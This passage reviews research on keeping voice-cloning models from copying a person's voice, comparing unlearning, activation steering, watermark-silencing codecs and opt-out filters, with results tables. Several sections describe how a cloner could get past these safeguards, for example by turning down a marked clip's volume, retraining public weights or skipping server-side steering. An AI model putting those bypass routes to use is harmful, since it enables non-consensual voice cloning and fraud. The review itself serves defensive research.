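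*Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) avoids the rounding. Its perturbation moves the continuous vectors that a tokeniser computes just before it picks a codebook entry, and relies on some of them crossing a boundary between entries. The same perturbation can also affect models that take the continuous vectors as input. This is the closest published method to an attack on the prompt, but its objective is to change the meaning that the vectors convey. A system can take the words from its tokens and most of the voice from elsewhere, as CosyVoice 2 does, so this kind of perturbation could spoil the tokens without affecting the embedding or the spectrogram.

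The second obstacle is that VALL-E generates one token at a time and draws each at random, so the software would have to trace a change in the clip through every draw. A defender could avoid this by using the model's training loss. Take a second real recording of the colleague, with phonemes $s$ and first-codebook tokens $c$, and let $\tilde c(x+\delta)$ be the tokens of the protected clip. For simplicity, $s$ also includes the phonemes of the clip. The defender would then solve

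$$\max_\delta\;-\log p\big(c\mid s,\tilde c(x+\delta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon\ \text{for every}\ i$$

This makes the colleague's real speech an unlikely continuation of his own protected clip. It needs VALL-E's weights and a softened codec, but no sampling. The optimisation might succeed by making the clip sound like somebody else, or just by making any speech an unlikely continuation. Measuring both SIM and WER would help to show which had happened. (Zhao, Meng and colleagues used the easier method of retraining the codec, but a speaker can't retrain a cloner's copy.) With a system like Qwen3-TTS, the defender would also need to add a term for the speaker encoder to the optimisation, since the cloner could leave out the prompt and use the embedding alone.

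## Can a model be retrained to forget a voice it can copy from a clip?

Researchers have retrained Voicebox, an infilling model that relies on the prompt route, to stop copying ten named people. It still clones everyone else almost as well as before. The same method has worked less well on StyleTTS 2, which has speaker encoders, and nobody seems to have published a test on a codec language model such as VALL-E.

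### Why deleting the recordings isn't enough

Machine unlearning usually tries to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain data. Kim and colleagues introduced the task for zero-shot text-to-speech in *Do Not Mimic My Voice*. They tried the most thorough version, retraining Voicebox from scratch without ten of its roughly 7,000 speakers. Given clips of those ten people, the retrained model copied their voices almost as well as the original did, with a speaker similarity (SIM) of 0.687, compared with 0.708 for the original. Real recordings of two different people average 0.09 on the same measure.

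The new model could do this because it takes the voice from the clip. The colleague who gave the conference talk was probably never in the training data, so the model may have no stored information about his voice to erase. A developer who wants to protect him therefore has to change how the model responds to his voice.

Penalising the model for copying a speaker doesn't work well either. Kim and colleagues tried reversing the usual training on the ten speakers, so that the model got worse at predicting their speech. They also tried pushing its output for those speakers as far as possible from the original model's. Neither objective has a limit, because an output can always get more wrong, and both damaged the model's cloning of other people. With the second, the model also got 47% of the words wrong for the forgotten speakers.

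### Giving the model something else to say

Kim et al.'s two methods instead train the model to replace the forgotten voice with another. In sample-guided unlearning, the software joins the colleague's clip to a recording of somebody else, along with both transcripts. It then hides all of the other person's speech and trains the model to fill it in. Voicebox would normally fill the gap in the colleague's voice, but the training target is the other person's voice.

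The drawback is that Voicebox, which normally learns from speech on both sides of a gap, here gets speech on only one side, and from the wrong person. Hiding a stretch in the middle of the joined recording would restore speech on both sides, but could teach the model to produce unnatural changes of tempo and rhythm.

Teacher-guided unlearning avoids the join. When Voicebox receives text and no clip, it speaks in a voice that depends on the random starting noise. A frozen copy of the original model, the teacher, reads the sentence this way, and the retrained model learns to produce the same speech when given the colleague's clip. With the notation used earlier for Voicebox, the loss for forgotten speakers is

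$$L_{\mathrm{forget}}=\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert m\odot\big(\bar u-v_{\theta^-}(\bar w,t,y,x^{f}_{\mathrm{ctx}})\big)\big\rVert^2,\qquad \bar x=\theta(y)$$

Here $\theta$ is the original model, $\theta^-$ is the model in training, and $x^{f}_{\mathrm{ctx}}$ is the visible part of the forgotten speaker's recording. The teacher's speech $\bar x$ replaces the real spectrogram in computing the mixture $\bar w$ and the direction $\bar u$. For everyone else, the model keeps the ordinary Voicebox loss given earlier, here called $L_{\mathrm{remain}}$, with the speaker's real recording as the target. The total is

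$$L_{\mathrm{total}}=0.2\,L_{\mathrm{remain}}+0.8\,L_{\mathrm{forget}}$$

The two parts of the loss count equally if the software sums it over all samples, because forgetting has four times the weight but forgotten speakers supplied only about 20% of the training samples.

In the earlier example, the noise in one cell was −1 and the colleague's real speech had the value 3, so the correct direction was 4. If the teacher's random voice has the value 1 in that cell, the correct direction becomes 2. If another random voice has the value 5, the correct direction becomes 6. The colleague's visible frames don't help the model predict which voice the teacher will use, so it does best by ignoring them and generating speech as if it had no clip.

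The retrained model must ignore them only for the colleague, so it has to recognise his voice. In that sense it contains more information about him than before. Kim and colleagues tested whether the model mistook similar-sounding people for forgotten speakers. They used clips of other people that had a SIM above 0.40 with at least one clip of a forgotten speaker. The similarity of clones made from those clips fell only from 0.637 to 0.622, so the model distinguished the voices well.

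That recognition may fail on recordings unlike those used in training. Kim and colleagues had about 20 minutes of audiobook speech from each of the ten speakers and set aside five minutes of it for testing. The results don't establish that a model trained on the colleague's studio recordings would also avoid copying his voice from a noisy voicemail.

### Results on Voicebox

| Method, ten speakers forgotten | SIM, forgotten speakers | SIM, other speakers | WER, forgotten speakers | WER, other speakers |
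|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.708 | 0.649 | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Trained again without them | 0.687 | 0.643 | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| Reversed training | 0.402 | 0.437 | 5.0% | 6.1% |
| Pushed away from original output | 0.179 | 0.408 | 47.2% | 5.2% |
| Sample-guided | 0.194 | 0.523 | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Teacher-guided | 0.169 | 0.631 | 2.4% | 2.5% |

Teacher guidance removed most of the clones' resemblance to the ten forgotten speakers and lowered similarity for other speakers by only 2.8%. Sample guidance worked nearly as well on the ten but lowered similarity for other speakers by about a fifth. Ratings from 25 listeners followed the same pattern, with clones of the forgotten speakers scoring 1.28 out of 5 for similarity after teacher-guided retraining, compared with 4.44 for the original model.

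The method also worked on a person outside the training data, whose SIM fell from 0.678 to 0.186. This result conflicts with the claim in *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* (Lee, Shin and Lee, 2026) that existing retraining approaches are limited to speakers seen in training. Kim and colleagues tested only one person outside the training data, but that person's case is the most relevant to the colleague.

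Scores for forgotten speakers barely changed with the number of people forgotten, at 0.164 for one, 0.159 for three and 0.169 for ten. But the ten-speaker model trained for 145,000 steps and the others for 10,000, so the comparison doesn't show that ten people are as easy to forget as one. Voicebox's original training took 500,000 steps. When Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment on a Voicebox trained on LibriTTS, they used only 10,000 steps for ten people. Similarity for other speakers fell by 10%, from 0.610 to 0.548, though the smaller training set may also have contributed to that loss.

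### Is the new voice really random?

Kim and colleagues wanted the replacement voice to vary. If the model always disguised the colleague by lowering his pitch, a cloner could raise it again. They therefore proposed a measure called spk-ZRF, for speaker-Zero Retrain Forgetting. For each sentence $i$, it compares the clone from the forgotten speaker's clip with speech that the original model generates from the text alone. The software computes a speaker embedding for each and applies the softmax function, which turns it into positive numbers that add up to 1. Call the results $p_i$ and $q_i$. The score is

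$$\text{spk-ZRF}=1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_i\,\Vert\,r_i)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_i\,\Vert\,r_i)\Big],\qquad r_i=\tfrac12(p_i+q_i)$$

A score near 1 means the clones differ little from randomly chosen voices. Teacher guidance raised the score for forgotten speakers from 0.846 to 0.871 and left it at 0.857 for everyone else. The original model scored 0.846 even though it copied those ten voices faithfully, so the useful part of the scale is very narrow.

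The measure also doesn't compare the clones with one another, so a model that always used the same average-sounding voice could score well. Suppose a voice were a single number, and random voices were equally often −1 or 1. A model that picked between them at random would differ from another random voice by an average squared distance of 2. A model that always produced 0 would differ by only 1, and so appear more random. The example is relevant to spk-ZRF because its divergence behaves much like a squared distance when $p_i$ and $q_i$ are close. Kim and colleagues also plotted the embeddings for eight forgotten speakers. The clones didn't group by the person in the clip, which is better evidence that the model had stopped copying that person's voice.

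### Forgotten voices can come back

Kim and colleagues tried to undo teacher guidance by training the model further on the forgotten speakers. With 15 minutes of audio per person, SIM for those people rose to 0.735, but the model became poor at copying anyone else. With one minute per person, SIM stayed at 0.162. They concluded that someone with 15 minutes of a person's speech could train any text-to-speech model to clone the voice and wouldn't need this one.

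That test probably makes forgetting look more permanent than it is. In *Continual Speaker Identity Unlearning with Minimal Interference*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) applied teacher guidance to one person at a time, as a company would if requests arrived over several months, and deleted each person's recordings afterwards. SIM for the first person fell from 0.721 to 0.164, but rose to 0.612 when the model was trained to forget another person.

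The second round of training contained no speech by the first person. It still used the ordinary loss for other speakers, which rewards the model for copying whatever clip it receives, and it included nothing to preserve the exception for the first person. With public weights, a cloner might therefore restore the model's ability to copy the colleague's voice by training on any large speech collection, without needing minutes of his speech. Kim, Kang and colleagues did not study deliberate attacks, so this is untested.

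A company could avoid the problem by training on every forgotten speaker again at each new request. But it would have to keep recordings of people who had asked it to delete their data. Training time would also grow. On two data-centre graphics cards, teacher guidance took 29 hours for one request and 87.5 hours for three together.

Kim, Kang and colleagues' own method, CORTIS, restricts the training instead. It changes only the 30% of weights that matter most for forgetting the new person relative to their importance for other speakers and earlier requests. It then removes from each update $\delta$ any movement along the main directions of earlier unlearning, which form the columns of a matrix $U$:

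$$\delta\leftarrow\delta-UU^{\top}\delta$$

Suppose a model had two weights, and forgetting the first person had mainly changed the first weight. If training to forget the second person would change the weights by (−0.3, 0.5), CORTIS would apply only (0, 0.5). Both restrictions matter. With only the first, SIM for the first two people rose to 0.334 and 0.397 after a third request.

With both, SIM for every forgotten speaker stayed below 0.18 after five requests. Each later request took much less computing, and the third needed 3.5 hours. However, SIM for everyone else dropped from 0.649 to 0.527, and a popular service might receive thousands of requests. The company also has to keep data computed from each forgotten person's recordings, including the directions in $U$. Kim, Kang and colleagues reject a rival method partly because it stores model weights derived from such recordings. Reconstructing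 a voice from $U$ would presumably be hard, but someone who wanted all traces of their voice removed could make the same objection to CORTIS.

### Speaker poisoning in StyleTTS 2

In *Targeted Speaker Poisoning Framework in Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech*, Trachu, Lertpetchpun and colleagues (2026) call the task speaker poisoning because the developer deliberately spoils one of the model's abilities. They retrained StyleTTS 2 for 60,000 steps, changing only the diffusion network that samples its style vectors.

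In half of the training examples, they replaced another person's clip with a forgotten speaker's but left the target unchanged. In their teacher-guided version, the target is what the original model produces from the other person's clip. In their encoder-guided version, it is the style encoder's own output for the other person. They also tried adding a triplet loss,

$$L_{\mathrm{triplet}}=\max\big(\lVert x-a\rVert^2-\lVert x-n\rVert^2+0.3,\;0\big)$$

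where $x$ is the diffusion network's output, $a$ is the target, and $n$ comes from a forgotten speaker. The loss reaches zero only when $x$ is clearly closer to the target than to the forgotten speaker.

For comparison, two other defences left the model unchanged and filtered the clips. An automatic filter used a speaker verification network to compare each clip with the forgotten speakers' recordings, and substituted another person's clip if the similarity exceeded 0.86. A perfect filter was given each speaker's identity in advance and replaced every clip from a forgotten speaker.

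The table gives the AUC (area under the curve) and the WER for clips of forgotten speakers. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen clone of an ordinary speaker resembles its clip more than a randomly chosen clone of a forgotten speaker does. A model that treats both groups alike scores 0.5, and one that separates them completely scores 1.

| Method | AUC, 1 speaker | AUC, 15 speakers | AUC, 100 speakers | WER, 1 speaker | WER, 15 speakers | WER, 100 speakers |
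|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 2.7% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Automatic filter | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| Perfect filter | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| Teacher-guided | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 2.6% | 2.7% | 2.8% |
| Encoder-guided | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 3.0% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Encoder-guided with triplet loss | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 7.9% | 3.9% | 5.3% |

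Trachu and colleagues say that the automatic filter fails to protect privacy, but the problem seems to be that it also replaced other speakers' clips. For one forgotten speaker, it lowered the similarity score (SIM) from 0.88 to 0.63, as the perfect filter did. It also lowered SIM for everyone else from 0.87 to 0.63, so it must have replaced nearly every clip. A stricter matching threshold might have made it useful.

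With one forgotten speaker, retraining with encoder guidance lowered SIM only to 0.77, less than half the way from a faithful copy's score to the perfect filter's 0.63. The triplet loss lowered it to 0.48 but made the speech less natural and harder to understand. Trachu and colleagues suspect that this loss pushed the vectors into regions the decoder had never learned to handle.

When the model was retrained to forget 100 speakers, it mostly stopped treating them differently from other people. Trachu and colleagues attribute this to crowding, since moving a vector away from one forgotten speaker can move it towards another. Training time may also matter. They used 60,000 steps regardless of the number of speakers, so each of the 100 received about a hundredth of the training that a single speaker did. Kim and colleagues trained Voicebox for much longer to forget ten speakers.

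Trachu and colleagues also compared every clone with all the forgotten speakers. The highest similarity stayed at 0.91 or above with both 15 and 100 forgotten speakers, which they take as a sign that voices still leak. But the perfect filter scores 0.91 and 0.94, even though it never gives the model a forgotten speaker's clip. With that many forgotten speakers, some ordinary voices will resemble one of them by chance, so a high score is weak evidence of leakage.

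Results were better for one speaker the model had not trained on. Teacher guidance lowered that speaker's SIM to 0.64, close to the perfect filter's 0.61. This is encouraging for the colleague, but the test again covered only one person, and Trachu and colleagues did not have listeners judge the results.

### Which part of the model has to change?

Kim and colleagues' teacher guidance needs a model that can generate speech without a clip. Voicebox can do this, but many models always require one. Trachu and colleagues instead give the teacher a clip of another person, which any zero-shot model accepts.

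When a separate encoder supplies the voice, the developer could retrain either the encoder or the generator. Retraining the encoder to produce a stranger's embedding from the colleague's clips seems simpler, because the generator doesn't change. But the generator could still produce his voice from his true embedding. A cloner could get that embedding by restoring the original encoder, which anyone can download for YourTTS and CosyVoice 2, or could use one saved before the change.

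Retraining the generator closes both of those gaps, because a saved embedding would still have to pass through the changed network. The generator would have to respond differently to every embedding close to the colleague's. That could also affect people with similar voices, and a cloner might find an embedding just outside the blocked region that still sounds like the colleague.

It matters which part of the generator is retrained. Trachu and colleagues retrained StyleTTS 2's diffusion network but left its style encoders and decoder unchanged. The diffusion network learned to produce the same kind of vectors as the encoders, so a cloner with the weights could probably skip it and send the encoders' vectors straight to the decoder. They dismiss filters for public models because a cloner can bypass them, but their own method may have the same weakness.

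A system that uses both routes needs retraining everywhere the voice enters. In CosyVoice 2, for example, if only the language model were retrained, the flow model could still add the colleague's timbre from his embedding and spectrogram. The retraining would also have to cover each mode the cloner can choose, such as Qwen3-TTS with the embedding alone.

### Codec language models

Kim, Kang and colleagues leave codec models such as VALL-E to future work. The closest published test aimed to block watermarked recordings rather than particular people. Zhao and colleagues, who also retrained the codec, tried to train VALL-E itself to refuse watermarked clips by making a special token the correct output for them. This didn't work, as SIM was 0.88 for ordinary clips and 0.87 for watermarked ones, and WER was also nearly the same.

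The researchers had expected that the watermark might not survive conversion to tokens, which would have left the model with nothing to recognise. A speaker's voice must survive the conversion, since VALL-E can copy it. The failure is therefore only weak evidence that such a model can't unlearn a named person's voice.

Sample guidance might even suit VALL-E better than Voicebox. VALL-E's first model always predicts from earlier tokens, so it would lose nothing by having context on only one side. The developer could place the colleague's tokens $\tilde c^{\,f}$ before another person's tokens $c^{\,r}$ and minimise

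$$L=-\sum_t\log p\big(c^{\,r}_{t}\mid c^{\,r}_{<t},\tilde c^{\,f},x\big)$$

where $x$ is the phonemes of both texts. One difficulty is that, after the first few tokens, the context already contains the other person's voice. The model could then predict well by following the most recent speech, and only the opening tokens would teach it to ignore the colleague. Giving those tokens extra weight might help.

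The developer would also have to retrain VALL-E's second model, because it also takes part of the voice from the clip. If left unchanged, the second model could put some of the colleague's voice back into speech that the first model had started in a different voice.

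## Can a running model refuse a voice without being retrained for it?

A service can accept a new opt-out request without new training. In *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, Lee and colleagues describe TruS, which needs only one recording of the person to change how F5-TTS behaves while it generates speech. However, the clone still keeps most of its resemblance to the speaker. Another approach trains a codec once to output silence when a clip contains a watermark, so that anyone can opt out by watermarking their recordings.

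### How TruS steers F5-TTS away from a voice

F5-TTS is a diffusion transformer. It turns noise into speech in steps, running the spectrogram through the same stack of layers at each step. Each layer produces activations, long lists of numbers that the next layer takes as input. TruS edits some of these activations and does not change the weights.

To prepare, the service runs F5-TTS on 30 recordings, each by a different person who has not opted out. It averages their activations at each layer $\ell$ and step $t$ to get $P^{(\ell,t)}$. When somebody asks for a clone of the colleague, the software takes the activation $X^{(\ell,t)}$ that his clip produces, subtracts the average, and scales the difference to length 1:

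$$S^{(\ell,t)}=\frac{X^{(\ell,t)}-P^{(\ell,t)}}{\lVert X^{(\ell,t)}-P^{(\ell,t)}\rVert}$$

This vector is the direction in which the colleague differs from a typical speaker. The software then removes the part of the activation that lies along it:

$$\bar X^{(\ell,t)}=X^{(\ell,t)}-\alpha\,\big(X^{(\ell,t)}\cdot S^{(\ell,t)}\big)\,S^{(\ell,t)}$$

Lee et al. set the strength $\alpha$ to 1.2. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, with an average of (1, 2) and a value of (4, 2) for the colleague. The difference is (3, 0), so $S$ is (1, 0). The colleague's component along $S$ is 4, and subtracting 1.2 × 4 from the first number gives (−0.8, 2). The second number stays the same because it already matches the average. The first falls below the average of 1 because the formula also removes the part that he shares with everyone else.

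Editing every activation this way could damage the speech, so TruS tries to pick the layers where the colleague stands out. For each layer, it computes the cosine similarity between his activations and the average ones, and takes the mean over all steps. It edits the layers whose mean similarity is below

$$\tau=\mu+k\sigma$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation across layers. The main results use $k=1$. If four layers had similarities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6, the threshold would be about 0.82, and TruS would edit all but the first. Within each chosen layer, it edits only the steps at which similarity is below that layer's own mean.

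With $k=1$ the rule excludes few layers and seems to matter little. For speakers in the training data, editing all layers gave a SIM of 0.462, compared with 0.477 under the rule, and slightly more word errors. For other speakers, SIM and word errors were almost the same with or without the rule.

The calculation also doesn't isolate the voice, because one clip can differ from an average of 30 in its room acoustics or mood as well. Lee and colleagues checked this with acted emotional speech and found that emotional similarity hardly changed, from 0.732 to 0.723. But F5-TTS had copied those speakers poorly even before steering, with a SIM of 0.217, so the test is weak evidence about clips that the model clones well.

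### How much of the voice remains

Lee and colleagues tested ten opted-out speakers from the training data and ten from outside it. They also reimplemented the two retraining methods that Kim and colleagues had developed on Voicebox. Training times are for two workstation graphics cards.

| Method on F5-TTS | Training time | SIM, opted-out speakers | SIM, other speakers | WER, opted-out speakers |
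|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | None | 0.657 | 0.678 | 3.36% |
| Sample-guided retraining | 48 hours | 0.106 | 0.290 | 3.70% |
| Teacher-guided retraining | 430 hours | 0.510 | 0.549 | 4.03% |
| TruS | None | 0.477 | 0.678 | 3.25% |

The opted-out speakers in the table come from the training data. For opted-out speakers who were not in that data, TruS lowered SIM from 0.668 to 0.488 and raised WER from 2.03% to 3.26%. The colleague would probably get about the same protection as someone whose speech was in the training data.

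That protection is weak. Sample-guided retraining gave the opted-out speakers something close to random voices, so its score of 0.106 is roughly what strangers would score. By that standard, TruS removed only a third of the resemblance. Zhang and colleagues, who used the same type of scoring network, treated anything above 0.25 as the same person, and TruS scored 0.477. Kim and colleagues used a different network, on which pairs of real recordings by one person averaged 0.66, with half between 0.57 and 0.76, while strangers averaged 0.09. On that scale, 0.477 would be low for one person but well above the average for strangers. Lee and colleagues report no listening test, so it is unclear whether the colleague's family would notice anything wrong.

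The comparison with retraining is less favourable to TruS than it looks. Teacher guidance had lowered SIM for forgotten speakers to 0.169 on Voicebox with almost no harm to other speakers, but it barely worked on F5-TTS. Lee and colleagues used the original code but don't explain the gap, and a retraining recipe tuned for one model may need different settings on another. Sample guidance hid the opted-out speakers much better than TruS did, but it also cut other speakers' similarity by more than half.

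TruS's lead over teacher guidance also depends on the number of people in the average. SIM for opted-out speakers in the training data was 0.525 with 50 people instead of 30, slightly worse than teacher guidance, and 0.535 with 10. Lee and colleagues chose 30 after seeing these results.

Lee and colleagues assumed that the 0.678 for other speakers would stay the same and copied it from the original model, because TruS does nothing when a clip is of someone who hasn't opted out. A real service would have to recognise the speaker in each clip, and would sometimes get it wrong.

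### Would steering work in other models?

Lee and colleagues say TruS should suit other diffusion transformers, but they tested it only on F5-TTS. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence about other designs. In *Decodability Is Not Controllability*, they edited activations to turn one speaker's clone into another's. They weren't working on opt-outs, but replacing a voice also hides the original.

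Their main model, VoxCPM2, generates speech piece by piece, as a codec language model does, but uses continuous values instead of tokens. For 60 ordered pairs of speakers, they took the difference between the two speakers' activations and added it at the positions that hold the reference clip. Adding it in the first layer of the eight-layer module they edited made all 60 clones sound more like the new speaker than the original one. SIM with the original speaker fell by 0.467, to 0.173, and WER hardly changed.

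The same edit in the last layer had no effect on any pair, even though a classifier could identify the speaker from those activations with 97% accuracy. The module passes only its final position to the part that makes sound. An edit to the clip's positions in the first layer can spread to the final position through later layers, but an edit to them in the last layer can't, because no layers follow it.

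A method like TruS could therefore choose the wrong layers in such a model. It selects layers where the colleague's activations are unusual, but changing those activations may not affect the sound. Zheng and colleagues also found that the direction of the edit matters. An equally large edit at right angles to the difference between the speakers lowered SIM with the original speaker by only 0.195.

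Steering towards a particular stranger's voice may work better than steering away from the colleague's. But adding the full difference between two people's activations replaces the first person's activations with the second's, so a service could get much the same result by swapping the reference clip before generation starts.

Another difficulty is that some systems use both routes. In dots.tts, the component that produces sound receives activations from a 28-layer network and a speaker embedding directly. The strongest edit to the network lowered SIM with the original speaker by only 0.197 and left 47.5% of words wrong. Removing the speaker embedding lowered SIM from 0.849 to 0.006. Zheng and colleagues give no WER for that test, so the speech may have been unusable, but the embedding was clearly essential to the voice. A version of TruS for dots.tts would have to change the embedding too.

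Nobody seems to have tried to remove a speaker's identity this way in a model that predicts codec tokens. *Controlling Speaking Rate in Autoregressive TTS via Activation Steering* (2026) steers models that generate speech step by step, but does so to change the speaking rate. The effects of an edit can build up in such models, as with the rising pitch in Qwen3-TTS.

### A codec that goes silent

Zhao and colleagues built a watermark check into EnCodec because they wanted a safeguard that would still work after a model's weights were released. A developer could instead put a separate detector in front of the model and stop whenever it finds a watermark, but anyone with the code could delete that check.

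One defence trains the audio codec EnCodec to reconstruct ordinary recordings but output silence for recordings marked with AudioSeal, a watermarking program. The training data contains equal numbers of each. VALL-E is then trained from scratch on tokens from ordinary recordings. When a cloner supplies a marked clip, VALL-E should receive tokens that stand for silence and have no voice to continue.

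A second version of the codec was also trained on filtered, compressed or otherwise edited recordings, because a cloner might make such edits to damage the mark.

| Codec | Clip | WER | SIM | Quality, out of 5 | Silence in the clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Unmarked | 14.1% | 0.88 | 3.74 | 5.6% |
| Ordinary | Marked | 13.9% | 0.88 | 3.77 | 5.6% |
| Trained without edits | Unmarked | 25.0% | 0.87 | 3.53 | 6.7% |
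| Trained without edits | Marked | 96.3% | 0.64 | 1.05 | 6.8% |
| Trained with edits | Unmarked | 15.0% | 0.85 | 3.64 | 17.3% |
| Trained with edits | Marked | 51.0% | 0.74 | 1.27 | 57.3% |

Zhao and colleagues prefer the version trained with edits, which has little effect on ordinary users. Its clones from marked clips are mostly silent and get half the words wrong. The remaining speech still resembles the speaker, with a SIM of 0.74, so the protection comes mainly from making the clone unusable. A patient cloner could still generate many versions and keep the best.

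The cloner could also try to remove the mark. The codec still recognised every marked clip after MP3 compression, and most of them after added noise. But lowering the volume cut detection accuracy to 53.5%. Since the codec wrongly rejected no unmarked clips, it must have detected only about 7 in 100 marked ones. Clones from these quieter marked clips had a SIM of 0.81 and a WER of 31.9%, against 0.85 and 18.2% for clones from unmarked clips with the same edit. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the system still rejects edited clips, but turning down the volume seems to restore much of the clones' quality.

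*Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (2026) reports that recent watermarks survive many conventional edits but remain vulnerable to neural codecs they weren't trained against. Zhao and colleagues' codec detected 87% of marked clips that had passed through EnCodec, but it had been trained on clips edited that way. Training a watermark with two newer codecs, Mimi and SNAC, gave promising results on codecs not used in training, so a developer could probably make watermarks more robust.

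Checking the input for the mark does avoid the risk that a detector will miss it in the finished clone. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *VoiceMark* that detectors for existing watermarks reached only around 50% accuracy on zero-shot clones, but VoiceMark's own watermark, which is tied to features of the speaker's voice, raised accuracy above 95%.

The method protects the prompt route only where the clip passes through the retrained codec. F5-TTS uses a spectrogram instead, so it has no codec to retrain. In CosyVoice 2, if Alibaba trained only the tokeniser to output silence, the colleague's embedding and spectrogram could still carry his voice to the flow model. An inaudible watermark would probably leave his embedding almost unchanged.

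A developer could train the speaker encoder to respond to the mark as well, or run each clip through the silencing codec and compute the embedding from its output. The second option is simpler, but someone with the weights could skip that step and give the encoder the original recording.

Like a protective perturbation, the mark protects only the recordings that the colleague adds it to. The codec reacts to any AudioSeal mark, whatever information it contains, so the colleague himself couldn't clone his voice from a marked recording and would need the unmarked original.

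### How would the service know who is in the clip?

TruS needs no watermark because the service keeps a list of opted-out speakers' embeddings and compares each new clip with it. Lee and colleagues describe this list but don't test the matching, which may be the harder part. In the speaker poisoning study, a similar filter at its default threshold also replaced nearly all the clips of people it should have left alone.

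A better threshold would help, but false matches become more likely as the list grows. Suppose the service wrongly matches one pair of strangers in 10,000. With 1,000 people on the list, and treating the comparisons as independent, about 9.5% of clips from people not on the list would match someone on it. A stricter threshold would reduce these errors but miss more clips of people who opted out, especially when the recording is noisy.

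*Inference-Time Target Speaker Unlearning in LLM-Based Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) describes a possible alternative to a fixed threshold, a system that suppresses opted-out speakers' words in transcripts. A small trained network compares each short slice of audio with stored embeddings of those speakers' voices, and the operator can change the list of speakers by supplying new voice samples. A cloning service that checked each slice this way might catch a clip that joins the colleague's speech to someone else's, which a single embedding for the whole clip could miss.

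A service that can recognise the colleague could refuse the request, which would leave no clone. TruS steers the model instead, and the resulting clone keeps most of the resemblance. Steering still gives usable speech to an ordinary user whom the service mistakes for the colleague, and it prevents a cloner from finding out who is on the list by seeing which requests fail. For someone worried about fraud, these seem like poor reasons to accept a SIM of 0.477.

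### A protected clip may not match the list

The colleague might want to both opt out of the service and add a protective perturbation to his recordings. The two could conflict, because many perturbations work by misleading a speaker encoder and the opt-out list relies on one. This is an inference from how the methods work, and nobody seems to have tested it on a cloning service.

Suppose the colleague protects his talk with Xu's method, which moves the embedding towards that of a distant speaker from a bank of 100. If the service uses a similar encoder, the clip will seem to be that speaker's and the request will go through. Li, Shi and colleagues' perturbations moved the embedding so far that a service would fail to match the clip to its real speaker at almost any threshold. A service might even choose the same ready-made speaker recogniser that Jin and colleagues used to optimise Enkidu.

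A perturbation that makes the matcher miss a voice does no harm if it also spoils the clone. The danger is a perturbation that evades the matcher but still lets the generator clone the voice, which seems most likely on the prompt route.

The conflict also depends on what the perturbation targets. A matcher like the one Li and colleagues used to score CloneShield's protected clips for YourTTS would probably still recognise the speaker. Xu's rejection rates don't show whether the same is true for Silence-the-Mimic, because they were measured on the cloned speech, not the protected clip.

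A cloner could exploit the weakness deliberately by perturbing an unprotected clip of the colleague until the service no longer recognises him. AntiFake's effect on F5-TTS suggests that the perturbation could also ruin the clone. But AntiFake targets four encoders and is designed to spoil cloning, whereas the cloner needs to get past only one matcher and can optimise the perturbation to keep the voice intact on a model of their choice.

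The service could add the protected recording's embedding to its list, but it might then block the stranger whose voice that embedding resembles. Checking the finished clone against the list seems better. If the clone sounds like the colleague, its embedding should match his even when the clip's did not. However, the service would have to generate the whole clone before it could refuse a request, and a model that copies background sound could carry some of the perturbation into the clone and cause the second check to fail too.

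### The operator has to keep the safeguard

All of these checks work only if whoever runs the model applies them. *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning* (Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues, 2026), another version of the speaker poisoning study, points out that users can bypass steering during generation once the weights are public, because it relies on control of the server. F5-TTS is already public, so anyone can run it without TruS.

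Zhao et al.'s codec would be harder to bypass because VALL-E was trained on its tokens. They argue that adapting VALL-E to an ordinary codec would take a lot of data and computing, but they didn't test this. They also started training their codec from an ordinary codec's weights, so the two codecs' tokens may still be similar enough to make the switch easier than they expect. A cloner may not need to switch, since an older model trained on an ordinary codec would accept the colleague's marked recording without any modification.
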